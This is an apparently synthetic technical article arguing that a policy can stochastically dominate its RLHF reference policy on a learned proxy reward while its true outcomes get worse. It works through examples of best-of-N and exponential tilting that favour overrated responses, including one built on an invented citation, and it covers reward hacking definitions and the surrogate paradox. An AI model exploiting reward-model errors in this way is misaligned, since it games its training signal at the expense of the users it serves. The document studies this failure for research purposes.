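# Stochastic Dominance on a Proxy Reward and Its Failure under Reward Misspecification

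## What a dominance certificate on a learned reward claims

Stochastic dominance ranks two uncertain prospects by their whole distributions. One prospect dominates another when its chance of clearing any given threshold is at least as high. Economists use the relation to compare gambles, investors use it to compare portfolios, and more recently machine-learning researchers have used it to compare policies. A policy is the rule that turns a situation or a prompt into a distribution over responses. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself.

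The comparison needs a number for each response. People care about the true outcome V, the score an ideal judge would give the response. No such judge is available to score millions of responses, so developers train a model to predict human judgements and use its output, the proxy reward U, in place of V. They also choose a reference policy for the learned policy to beat, usually the model before reinforcement learning. A dominance certificate is a finding that the learned policy's proxy rewards dominate those of the reference policy.

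### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Developers train most reward models as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example responses. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher on the reward model.

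Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the middle stage with a question from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, about who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but nobody can tell from that label alone whether the reason was the name, the caution or the extra length.

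The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It makes the probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x,a)-U(x,b))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt. *a* wins half the time when the gap is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Fitting finds the scores that make people's choices most probable. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score on one prompt does not change how well the scores fit.

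Reward misspecification means any difference between U and V, and a fitted reward model always has some, partly because it is fitted to a finite number of noisy comparisons. People also disagree, but the standard model treats all labels as if they came from one shared set of preferences, even though a dataset like PRISM covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The harder problem, as Liu and colleagues describe it, comes from using the score as a target. Even if the reward model is accurate on average over the responses that annotators saw, training will push the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in that data. Responses that the reward model overrates are overrepresented among those with very high U, and in practice they tend to be repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style.

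### Better at every quantile

Write $F_X(t)$ for the probability that a random quantity X comes out at t or lower. X has first-order stochastic dominance over Y when

$$F_X(t) \le F_Y(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

"Dominance" without qualification means this first-order relation. An equivalent definition uses quantiles. The quantile $Q_X(q)$ is the value below which a share q of outcomes falls, and X dominates Y when $Q_X(q) \ge Q_Y(q)$ for every q between 0 and 1. Take three policies whose responses score 0, 1, 2 or 3:

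| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Policy A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Policy B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |

Policy A dominates the reference policy because it is less likely to score 0 (20% against 40%) and less likely to score 1 or less (60% against 80%). Equivalently, when each policy's responses are ranked from worst to best, A's score is at least as high as the reference policy's at every point. At the 30% mark A has a 1 and the reference policy has a 0, at the 50% mark both have a 1, and at the 70% mark A has a 2 and the reference policy has a 1.

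Policy B has the highest mean of the three, but it does not dominate the reference policy, because it scores 0 half the time. The reference policy does not dominate B either, because only B ever scores 3. Dominance is only a partial order, and many pairs of distributions are incomparable.

Dominance has a second characterization. X dominates Y exactly when $E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)]$ for every non-decreasing utility function u, meaning every u that never values a higher score less. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) credits this result to Hadar and Russell (1969). If X dominates Y, X's quantile is at least as large as Y's at every rank. Applying a non-decreasing u preserves that order, and averaging over ranks gives the inequality. For the converse, let u be 1 above some threshold t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then the chance of exceeding t, so requiring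 the inequality for every t gives back the definition. Comparing means is the special case u(x) = x. In the table, somebody who cares only about avoiding a score of 0 gets an expected utility of 0.8 from A, 0.6 from the reference policy and 0.5 from B.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It requires only that X's average over the worst share of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), be at least as high as Y's for every size of that share. Equivalently, X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every non-decreasing concave utility function. X may therefore be lower than Y at some high quantiles if its gains at lower quantiles are large enough.

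### Why a higher mean is not enough

Policy B gets more 3s but also more 0s, and an average can hide those extra 0s. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem in reinforcement learning generally, where a policy that maximizes expected reward may keep taking risky actions as long as high rewards elsewhere offset them.

The case for dominance is strongest for harm. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. It maximizes helpfulness while holding the average cost below a limit. A cost model is a proxy reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that a limit on the average does not rule out rare, severe failures such as toxic output or leaks of private data. A policy can stay under the limit while making a few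 harmful responses much worse if it makes many harmless ones slightly milder. Dominance forbids this because it requires the learned policy's cost to be no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile.

Developers could instead penalize the mean with a risk measure such as variance or CVaR at one chosen level. They would then have to choose the measure and its weight, and Cen and colleagues consider such choices usually ad hoc. Dominance avoids the choice because it covers every non-decreasing utility, but as a result it rejects many policies that most people would call improvements.

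### From portfolios to policies

Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, trace stochastic dominance from statistical papers by Mann and Whitney in 1947 and Lehmann in 1955 into the economics of the 1960s. Its use as a constraint came later, through finance. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, studied how to maximize an objective over only those choices whose random outcome dominates a fixed benchmark. For an investor, the benchmark can be a market index or an existing portfolio, as in Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2010), *Portfolio Optimization with Risk Control by Stochastic Dominance Constraints*.

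A Lagrange multiplier is ordinarily a number, the rate at which the optimal value changes as a constraint is tightened. With a second-order dominance constraint, the multiplier is a non-decreasing, concave utility function. With the first-order constraints of Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2003), *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization*, the function is non-decreasing but need not be concave. Models of this kind require that some available choice dominate the benchmark (Xu and Liesiö, 2025). A reference policy that training could leave unchanged meets this condition, since every policy weakly dominates itself.

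Haskell and Jain (2012) extended dominance constraints to sequential decisions in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action earns a reward and affects the state in which the agent acts next. Haskell and Jain showed that a second-order dominance constraint on the distribution of rewards can be written as linear constraints on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a linear program can find the best policy. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used dominance to select actions by their return, the discounted sum of later rewards. Cen and colleagues used no fixed benchmark and looked for a policy that no other available policy dominates. Chittepu and colleagues used the fine-tuned model as a benchmark and replaced Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a training constraint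 derived from dominance.

An investor's return is money, which is what the investor wants, so only its probability distribution is in question. In RLHF, the random quantity is instead the output of a fitted model.

### How a policy comes to dominate its reference

Dominance on U is easy to produce. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. If a single draw scores t or less with probability F(t), the best of N does so with probability $F(t)^N$, which is never larger than F(t). The output therefore dominates the policy that produced the draws, whatever the reward model. With N = 2, the reference policy in the table would return a response scoring 0 in 16% of cases instead of 40%.

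Training changes the policy itself. The usual objective rewards a high U and charges for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[U] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the learned policy π has moved from the reference policy. It starts from the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a response is under π than under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over π's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact optimum,

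$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This reweighting by the exponential of the proxy reward is exponential tilting. With β = 1 it turns the reference policy's 40%, 40% and 20% into roughly 13%, 37% and 50%. The mean rises from 0.8 to 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 0.28 nats. The tilted policy must dominate the reference policy, because the density ratio rises with U and probability can only move up the scale. Real training reaches this optimum only approximately, which is one reason to check for dominance at all.

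A dominance certificate on the learned reward U does not establish that the responses are better under the true reward V. Overoptimization is the regime in which further gains in U lower V. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. The KL penalty is meant to prevent overoptimization. Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, and Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

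To observe this failure, experimenters replace V with a gold reward, which is either a stronger reward model or a check of whether the answer is correct. They can then plot a calibration curve, which shows the average gold reward of responses at each rank of proxy reward. If the curve bends down at the top ranks, stronger selection can eventually lower the average gold reward, because best-of-N and tilting both move probability towards those ranks. The risk is greater when the error U − V has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, because the highest scores may then be mostly error.

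### The certificate written out

A certificate usually pools responses over many prompts, which can affect whether dominance holds. Suppose there are two equally common prompts. The reference policy scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while the learned policy scores 2 and 0. Sorted, the scores are 0 and 1 for the reference policy and 0 and 2 for the learned policy, so the learned policy dominates even though it does worse on the second prompt. Adding 10 to every score on the second prompt does not change how well the reward model fits human comparisons between responses to the same prompt. But the scores become 0 and 11 for the reference policy and 2 and 10 for the learned policy, so the learned policy no longer dominates. Both versions fit the preference data equally well, so the data cannot be used to tell which is right.

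There is also sampling error, since an evaluator can score only finitely many responses from each policy and has to estimate the quantiles from them. Leave that aside and suppose the two distributions are known exactly. With prompts x from a distribution D, the certificate then reads:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[U(x,y) \ge t\big] \;\ge\; \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[U(x,y) \ge t\big] \quad \text{for every } t$$

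For a cost model, the inequality reverses. By Hadar and Russell's theorem, the certificate also guarantees that the expected value of every non-decreasing function of U is at least as high. But both sides of the inequality are probabilities of events about U, under two different policies. The inequality doesn't include V or any assumption connecting U to V, so a policy can satisfy it at every t while its true outcomes get worse.

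## Proof that proxy dominance leaves true outcomes undetermined

An example with four possible responses shows that a policy can dominate the reference policy on proxy reward while having much worse true outcomes. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A, B, C or D, each with probability 1/4. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their true outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 0. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives its highest score to D, the worst response. D might be a fluent answer that relies on an invented citation.

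Best-of-N returns D whenever at least one of the N draws is D, which happens with probability $1-(3/4)^N$. It returns C when no draw is D and at least one is C, which happens with probability $(3/4)^N-(1/2)^N$. The probabilities of the lower-ranked outcomes follow the same pattern.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
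| Best-of-2 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 43.8% | 3.125 | 1.375 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.4% | 68.4% | 3.617 | 0.883 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 90.0% | 3.896 | 0.296 |

The policy in each row dominates the reference policy on the proxy. The chance of scoring 3 or less falls from 75% to 56%, 32% and 10% as N grows, and the chances of scoring 2 or less and 1 or less also fall.

Best-of-2 and best-of-4 return C slightly more often than the reference policy does, so they produce more 3s as well as more 0s, and neither they nor the reference policy dominates on V. From N = 5 onwards, the reference policy dominates on V. At N = 8, it reaches a true outcome of at least 1 in 75% of cases, compared with 10% for best-of-8, at least 2 in 50% compared with 10%, and at least 3 in 25% compared with 9.6%. By Hadar and Russell's theorem, everyone who values a higher true outcome at least as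 much as a lower one should then keep the reference policy, whatever their attitude to risk. But applied to U, the same theorem implies that everyone who values a higher U at least as much as a lower one should choose best-of-8.

### A harmful V for every change of policy

The numbers in the example are not special. Take any learned policy π that differs from the reference policy, and define the true outcome like this:

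$$V(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(y \mid x) < \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If π differs from the reference policy, it must make some responses less likely, because both policies' probabilities add up to one. Let V be 1 on those responses and 0 on all others. Since V takes only two values and π returns responses with V = 1 less often, the reference policy dominates on V. If the 0 and the 1 are swapped, π dominates instead. Neither definition uses the proxy reward U, so a certificate that π dominates on U is compatible with both.

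Nobody expects the real V to be as adverse as the constructed one. The construction establishes that proxy dominance and true outcomes are logically independent, but not that harm is likely. To rule out the harmful V, a developer needs evidence about V itself, such as human ratings of the learned policy's own responses.

### Why optimizers earn the certificate automatically

An inconclusive test can still be informative if policies with bad true outcomes tend to fail it. Dominance on the proxy gives no such information about best-of-N and exponential tilting, because both always pass. The same argument applies to both methods.

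Suppose the density ratio between the learned policy and the reference policy depends on a response only through its proxy reward. Call the ratio w(U). For any threshold t,

$$\Pr_{\pi}[U \ge t] = \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[U \ge t] \cdot E_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w(U) \mid U \ge t\big].$$

The average of w over the reference policy's responses is 1, because π's probabilities add up to one. If w never decreases as U rises, its average over responses scoring t or more is at least its average over the rest, and hence at least 1. So π scores t or more at least as often as the reference policy does. Since this holds for every t, π's scores stochastically dominate the reference policy's.

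The argument applies directly to exponential tilting, whose density ratio to the reference policy is $e^{U/\beta}/Z(x)$. It also applies to best-of-N. If we rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the returned response's density on that scale as $N u^{N-1}$, which rises from 0 at u = 0 to N at u = 1.

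Averaging over prompts preserves the result, since an average of larger probabilities is larger. Preference data determine the reward only up to a constant on each prompt, but this does not affect the result because these optimizers dominate on each prompt separately.

Gans (2026) proves stochastic dominance for tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He assumes that the reward equals the true probability that a response is acceptable, and concludes that RLHF improves welfare for every non-decreasing utility. The welfare conclusion depends on this assumption, but the dominance step does not, so dominance also holds for a learned reward U.

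The certificate therefore cannot distinguish good optimization from overoptimization. If D's true outcome in the example were 4 instead of 0, the proxy side of the table would stay the same, but the true mean under best-of-8 would rise from 0.296 to 3.896.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true mean can change as optimization gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives the same four patterns from the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With very many draws,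 the selected response almost always comes from the group with the higher extreme scores.

Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with correct responses averaging one point higher. If the standard deviation is 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones, the paper's rough formula puts the crossover at about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25 instead, the crossover is at about 3,000 draws. The crossover occurs without heavy-tailed error, and selection satisfies proxy dominance at every N on both sides of it.

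Khalaf and colleagues also state that the true mean changes direction at most once as N grows, for any bounded, non-negative true outcome, but this claim is too broad. Let V be 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The true mean under best-of-N then rises from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.07 at N = 30, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 5,000. This is consistent with the result of Gui and colleagues that the true mean can change direction no more often than the calibration curve does.

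### Real training can miss dominance

Developers cannot run exact tilting on a language model because, as Khalaf and colleagues note, picking each next token would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. Developers instead use policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's parameters to make responses with above-average reward more likely. These methods can fail to achieve dominance even when the reward is perfect.

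*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model with a single prompt. Each response has a logit, its log-probability before normalization. When responses share no features, a response's logit changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its reward minus the policy's mean reward, so for the same reward difference, the logits of more probable responses change faster.

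Shang and colleagues use rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for poor ones. Suppose the policy starts at 1% on the best response, 39% on the mediocre one and 1% on each of sixty poor ones, for a mean reward of −0.278. The mediocre logit grows at 0.39 × 1.078, or about 0.42, and the best one at 0.01 × 1.278, or about 0.013. Normalization subtracts about 0.16 from each of these rates to give the growth of the log-probability, so the best response becomes rarer while the mean reward rises. Dominance fails because the policy reaches a reward of 1 less often than the reference policy did. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck near the mediocre response for arbitrarily long if the best one starts rare enough.

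A dominance check on a trained model therefore gives information about the optimizer. A failure may mean that training has removed rare excellent responses, but neither a failure nor a pass is evidence about whether the reward model is correct.

### A proxy that looks accurate on the reference policy

One objection to the four-response example is that its reward model is plainly bad. Over the reference policy's responses, U and V have a correlation of −0.2, and any developer who checked would notice. Gans gives an example that would survive such a check. He writes the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature s that raters happened to reward:

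$$U = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)s$$

His "Goodhart amplification" proposition gives the distribution of V after tilting. Tilting multiplies the weight of responses at true level v by $e^{\alpha v/\beta}$, which is the intended effect, and also by the average of $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$ among responses at that level. If the spurious feature s is stronger among bad responses, the second factor raises their weight relative to good responses, counteracting the first. The proposition is an identity and does not by itself imply harm, since a spurious feature that accompanies good responses would speed up the improvement.

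In his example α is 0.6 and the reference policy has three responses:

| | Probability | True outcome | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Faulty | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The correlation between U and V across the reference policy's responses is 0.88, and the mean true outcome is 0.743. As β shrinks, tilting first moves probability from the fair response to the good one, because their proxy rewards are far apart. The proxy rewards of the good and faulty responses differ by only 0.02, so the shift between those two comes at smaller β.

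| β | Share of faulty responses | Mean true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

All of these policies dominate the reference policy on the proxy, but at β = 0.005 the reference policy dominates on true outcomes. Gans proves the limiting result that strong enough optimization must make true outcomes worse than they were at the start. The loss does require strong optimization, since the true mean drops below 0.743 only when β is under about 0.008, which is small compared with the 0.16 spread in proxy rewards.

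Best-of-N shows the same pattern on these three responses. The true mean peaks at 0.844 with four draws and is below the reference policy's with 19 or more. Gui and colleagues explain that the decline comes late because best-of-N mostly selects from the top 1/N of the ranks, so a defect in the top 2% has little effect until N is fairly large. With 64 draws, about half of all selections are in the top 1%, where few evaluation examples fall.

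*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower mean true reward than the reference policy. Gans's proxy meets both conditions. A dominance certificate compares the same two policies, but only on the proxy.

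The problem can also occur when a proxy ranks the whole population of responses accurately. In one set of simulations, Gui and colleagues gave the proxy Gaussian errors that were largest where the true outcome was lowest. With enough draws, the highest scores go to bad responses with large lucky errors, and in theory the true mean falls to the worst possible value. In four of six such settings, the true mean began to fall within 512 draws. One of these four had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so the proxy ordered most responses correctly. The scores were synthetic and chosen to trigger the failure, so they don't show how often real reward models behave this way.

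### How rarely a proxy is safe for every policy

The cases so far followed a particular optimizer. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked instead whether a proxy could be safe whatever path the optimizer took. They call two reward functions U and V hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher mean U but a lower mean V than another, and unhackable otherwise.

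In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders.

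That safety disappears once the robot can randomize. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns 0.9 and 1.9, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must be either equivalent, so that both order all the policies identically, or trivial, so that one of them gives every policy the same mean.

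For a single prompt, the means of U and V are both sums of the responses' scores, weighted by the responses' probabilities. Unless V is a constant plus a positive multiple of U, some small shift of probability raises one mean and lowers the other. This remains true if the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, because that set still contains an open set.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needed but their theorem omitted: the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The finite result offers little reassurance about language models, because they sample their responses and training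 can adjust the probabilities continuously.

The theorem compares means, so its conclusion may not carry over to dominance. Let three responses have proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3 and true outcomes 0, 1 and 1.5. The two rewards order the responses identically, yet they are hackable. Always giving the middle response earns 1 on both, while an even mix of the other two earns an average of 1.5 on the proxy and 0.75 on the true outcome. A dominance requirement rejects replacing the middle response with that mix, because the mix scores 0 half the time. Dominance thus protects against a proxy that orders responses correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong.

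Dominance on the proxy U does not rule out a lower mean true reward V if U puts even one pair of responses in the wrong order. Moving some probability from the truly better response to the one with the higher proxy reward, with everything else fixed, gives a policy that dominates the old one on U but has a lower mean V. In the four-response example, moving probability from C to D does this. Any reward model fitted to noisy comparisons over many prompts will misorder some pairs.

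The results of Skalse and colleagues cover finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because a tiny disagreement on a single pair of policies makes the rewards hackable, even if no training run would visit that pair. Hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". Similarly, the misordered pair proves that a harmful policy with a certificate exists, but leaves open whether training would find it.

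### Errors that help training

Shang and colleagues prove that some errors in the reward are useful. They classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they change the speed at which policy gradient raises the true outcome.

An error is usually harmless if it gives a response a proxy reward below the policy's starting average, because training will not make that response more likely. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never produces is also harmless, because policy gradient weights each response by its probability.

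This second result is compatible with Gans's example, in which a response with a starting share of 2% takes over, because the two assume different lengths of training. Shang and colleagues fix a training time T and require the erroneous responses' starting probability to be exponentially small in T. Even at T = 1, with features of unit length and an error of size 1, their bound guarantees that the policy stays within 0.01 of its error-free path only if that probability is below about one in a million. This condition is sufficient, so training may tolerate a much higher probability in practice. Gans lets optimization run without limit, and no fixed nonzero starting probability stays small enough to meet the condition as T grows.

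A proxy error can be beneficial when it gives a mediocre response a low score. Suppose the proxy scores the mediocre response −1, like the poor ones, in the earlier example of a policy with one best, one mediocre and sixty poor responses. Only the best response then has an above-average reward, so its probability rises throughout training. The policy therefore meets the conditions for the certificate on this wrong proxy, though it did not when trained on the correct reward. The true mean falls at first, as the mediocre response loses probability to poor ones, and later rises towards 1. Shang and colleagues prove that the error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time when the best response is rare enough. A policy certified on a wrong reward can therefore have better true outcomes than accurate training would have reached in the same time.

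Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, with separate features for each response in the main theorem. To test whether the idea holds in a real model, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and another gave credit only when both were met. When the model started much better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with unequal starting rates where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed.

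They also tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much training on it helps. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the gold reward. Ranking accuracy, the standard benchmark measure, had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the gain in gold reward. An adjusted measure that doesn't penalize probably harmless errors usually did better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative. The gold reward was also a learned model that makes errors, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger or weaker. They found similar trends with a GPT model as the judge.

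## Conditions under which proxy dominance carries over to true outcomes

Medical statisticians face a problem with the same structure. The outcome that matters in a drug trial, such as survival, can take years to observe, so investigators often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators first approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also lowered the risk of cardiovascular death. The drug corresponds to the learned policy, the control group to the reference policy, the surrogate to U and the outcome to V. Statisticians have worked out conditions under which a better result on the surrogate guarantees a better outcome.

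### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the standard criteria of the time.

Suppose each extra unit of some marker in the blood adds a month of life for 60% of patients and takes a month away from the other 40%. Raising everyone's marker by one unit would add 0.2 months on average, so the marker looks like a good target. Suppose a drug then raises it by 1 unit in the first group and by 5 units in the second. The average marker level rises by 2.6 units, but average survival falls by 1.4 months. The drug acts only through the marker and raises it in every patient, but survival falls on average because the drug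 raises the marker most in the patients whom the marker harms.

Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, attribute the paradox to unobserved confounders, which here would be whatever trait separates the two groups. They also use whole distributions instead of averages, which brings the question close to stochastic dominance.

Part of the medical definition concerns what would happen if a patient's marker rose. This has no counterpart for a policy, because a response's score under a fixed reward model can't change unless the response does. For policies, the useful question is whether responses with higher scores tend to have better true outcomes.

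### Three conditions and a proof

Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, list three conditions that rule out the paradox and credit them to Parast, Cai and Tian (2024). Write $G_\pi(v \mid u)$ for the probability that a response from policy π has a true outcome of at least v, given that its proxy reward is u. In the terms used for policies, the conditions are:

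- **C1.** A higher score makes a good true outcome more likely, or at least no less likely: $G(v \mid u)$ never falls as u rises, for any v.
- **C2.** The learned policy dominates the reference policy on U.
- **C3.** At any given score, the learned policy's true outcomes are no worse than the reference policy's: $G_\pi(v \mid u) \ge G_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid u)$ for every u and v.

C2 is the dominance certificate. With C1 and C3 added, dominance on V follows in three lines:

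$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr_\pi[V \ge v] = E_\pi[G_\pi(v \mid U)] &\ge E_\pi[G_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid U)] && \text{by C3} \\
&\ge E_{\mathrm{ref}}[G_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid U)] && \text{by C1 and C2} \\
&= \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}[V \ge v]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from Hadar and Russell's theorem. By C1, $G_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid U)$ is a non-decreasing function of U, and dominance on U never lowers the expected value of such a function. Since v is arbitrary, the learned policy dominates on V. Hughes and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the same conditions, that a randomly chosen treated patient is more likely than not to do better than a randomly chosen control.

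The proof uses C1 only for the reference policy. If C1 holds only for the learned policy, the same argument works with the two inequalities in the opposite order.

Sufficient conditions for avoiding the surrogate paradox were published before the paradox was named. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, credit three of them to Wang and Taylor's *A measure of the proportion of treatment effect explained by a surrogate marker* (2002). Chen and colleagues and Ju and Geng then studied treatments that affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Wu and co-authors (2011) dropped that restriction and worked with observed averages. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017), Wu's conditions require the mean outcome to rise with the surrogate in the treatment group, the control group, or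 both, and to be no lower under treatment at each surrogate level.

For general distributions, conditions on averages guarantee only a higher average true outcome, not dominance. Suppose responses scoring 1 always have a true outcome of 1, while those scoring 2 have a true outcome of 0 or 3 with equal probability. The mean true outcome rises with the score, from 1 to 1.5, but the chance of a true outcome of at least 1 falls from 100% to 50%. A policy that switches from the first kind of response to the second therefore improves the mean true outcome but does not dominate the original policy on true outcomes. According to Hsiao and Parast, the 2011 paper dealt with particular families of models. In some of them, such as one-parameter exponential families, a single parameter determines the whole distribution, so a higher mean raises every quantile.

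A policy can also dominate on V while harming many individuals. Ma and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate harms nobody, and the treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. Yet 23.5% of patients would have had a good outcome only without the treatment. A medical trial cannot observe this directly, because each patient either receives the drug or does not. But an evaluator who can rate V can run both policies on the same prompts and find those on which the learned policy does worse.

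### Reweighting responses by score alone

On a fixed prompt, best-of-N and exponential tilting multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy reward. Responses with the same score therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, so the distribution of V at each score is unchanged and C3 holds with equality. Medical statisticians call this equality the Prentice criterion, after a 1989 paper. Under this criterion, the outcome is independent of the treatment given the surrogate.

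C2 also holds, because the factor never falls as the score rises, so only C1 can fail. In the four-response example, the probability that the true outcome is at least 1 is 100% at scores of 1, 2 and 3, but 0% at a score of 4, where the only response is D. This violation alone makes best-of-8 much worse than the reference policy. If D's true outcome were 4, C1 would hold, and best-of-N would dominate the reference policy on V for every N.

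A violation of C1 breaks dominance on V even when it is much too small to lower the mean. In Gans's example, tilting of any strength makes the faulty response more common, which lowers the chance of avoiding the worst outcome even at strengths where the mean true outcome rises. This counts as a failure if the certificate was meant to protect against faulty responses, but not if it was only meant to ensure a better average.

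For methods that reweight by score alone, C1 is also necessary to guarantee that dominance carries over. If it fails on the reference policy's responses, then for some v, a lower score is more likely than a higher one to come with a true outcome of at least v. Moving a little probability from the lower score to the higher one, without changing the mix of responses at either score, gives a policy that meets C2 and C3 but reaches v less often, as with the misordered pair earlier. C1 is stricter than requiring a calibration curve that never falls, because the curve shows only the average of V at each rank.

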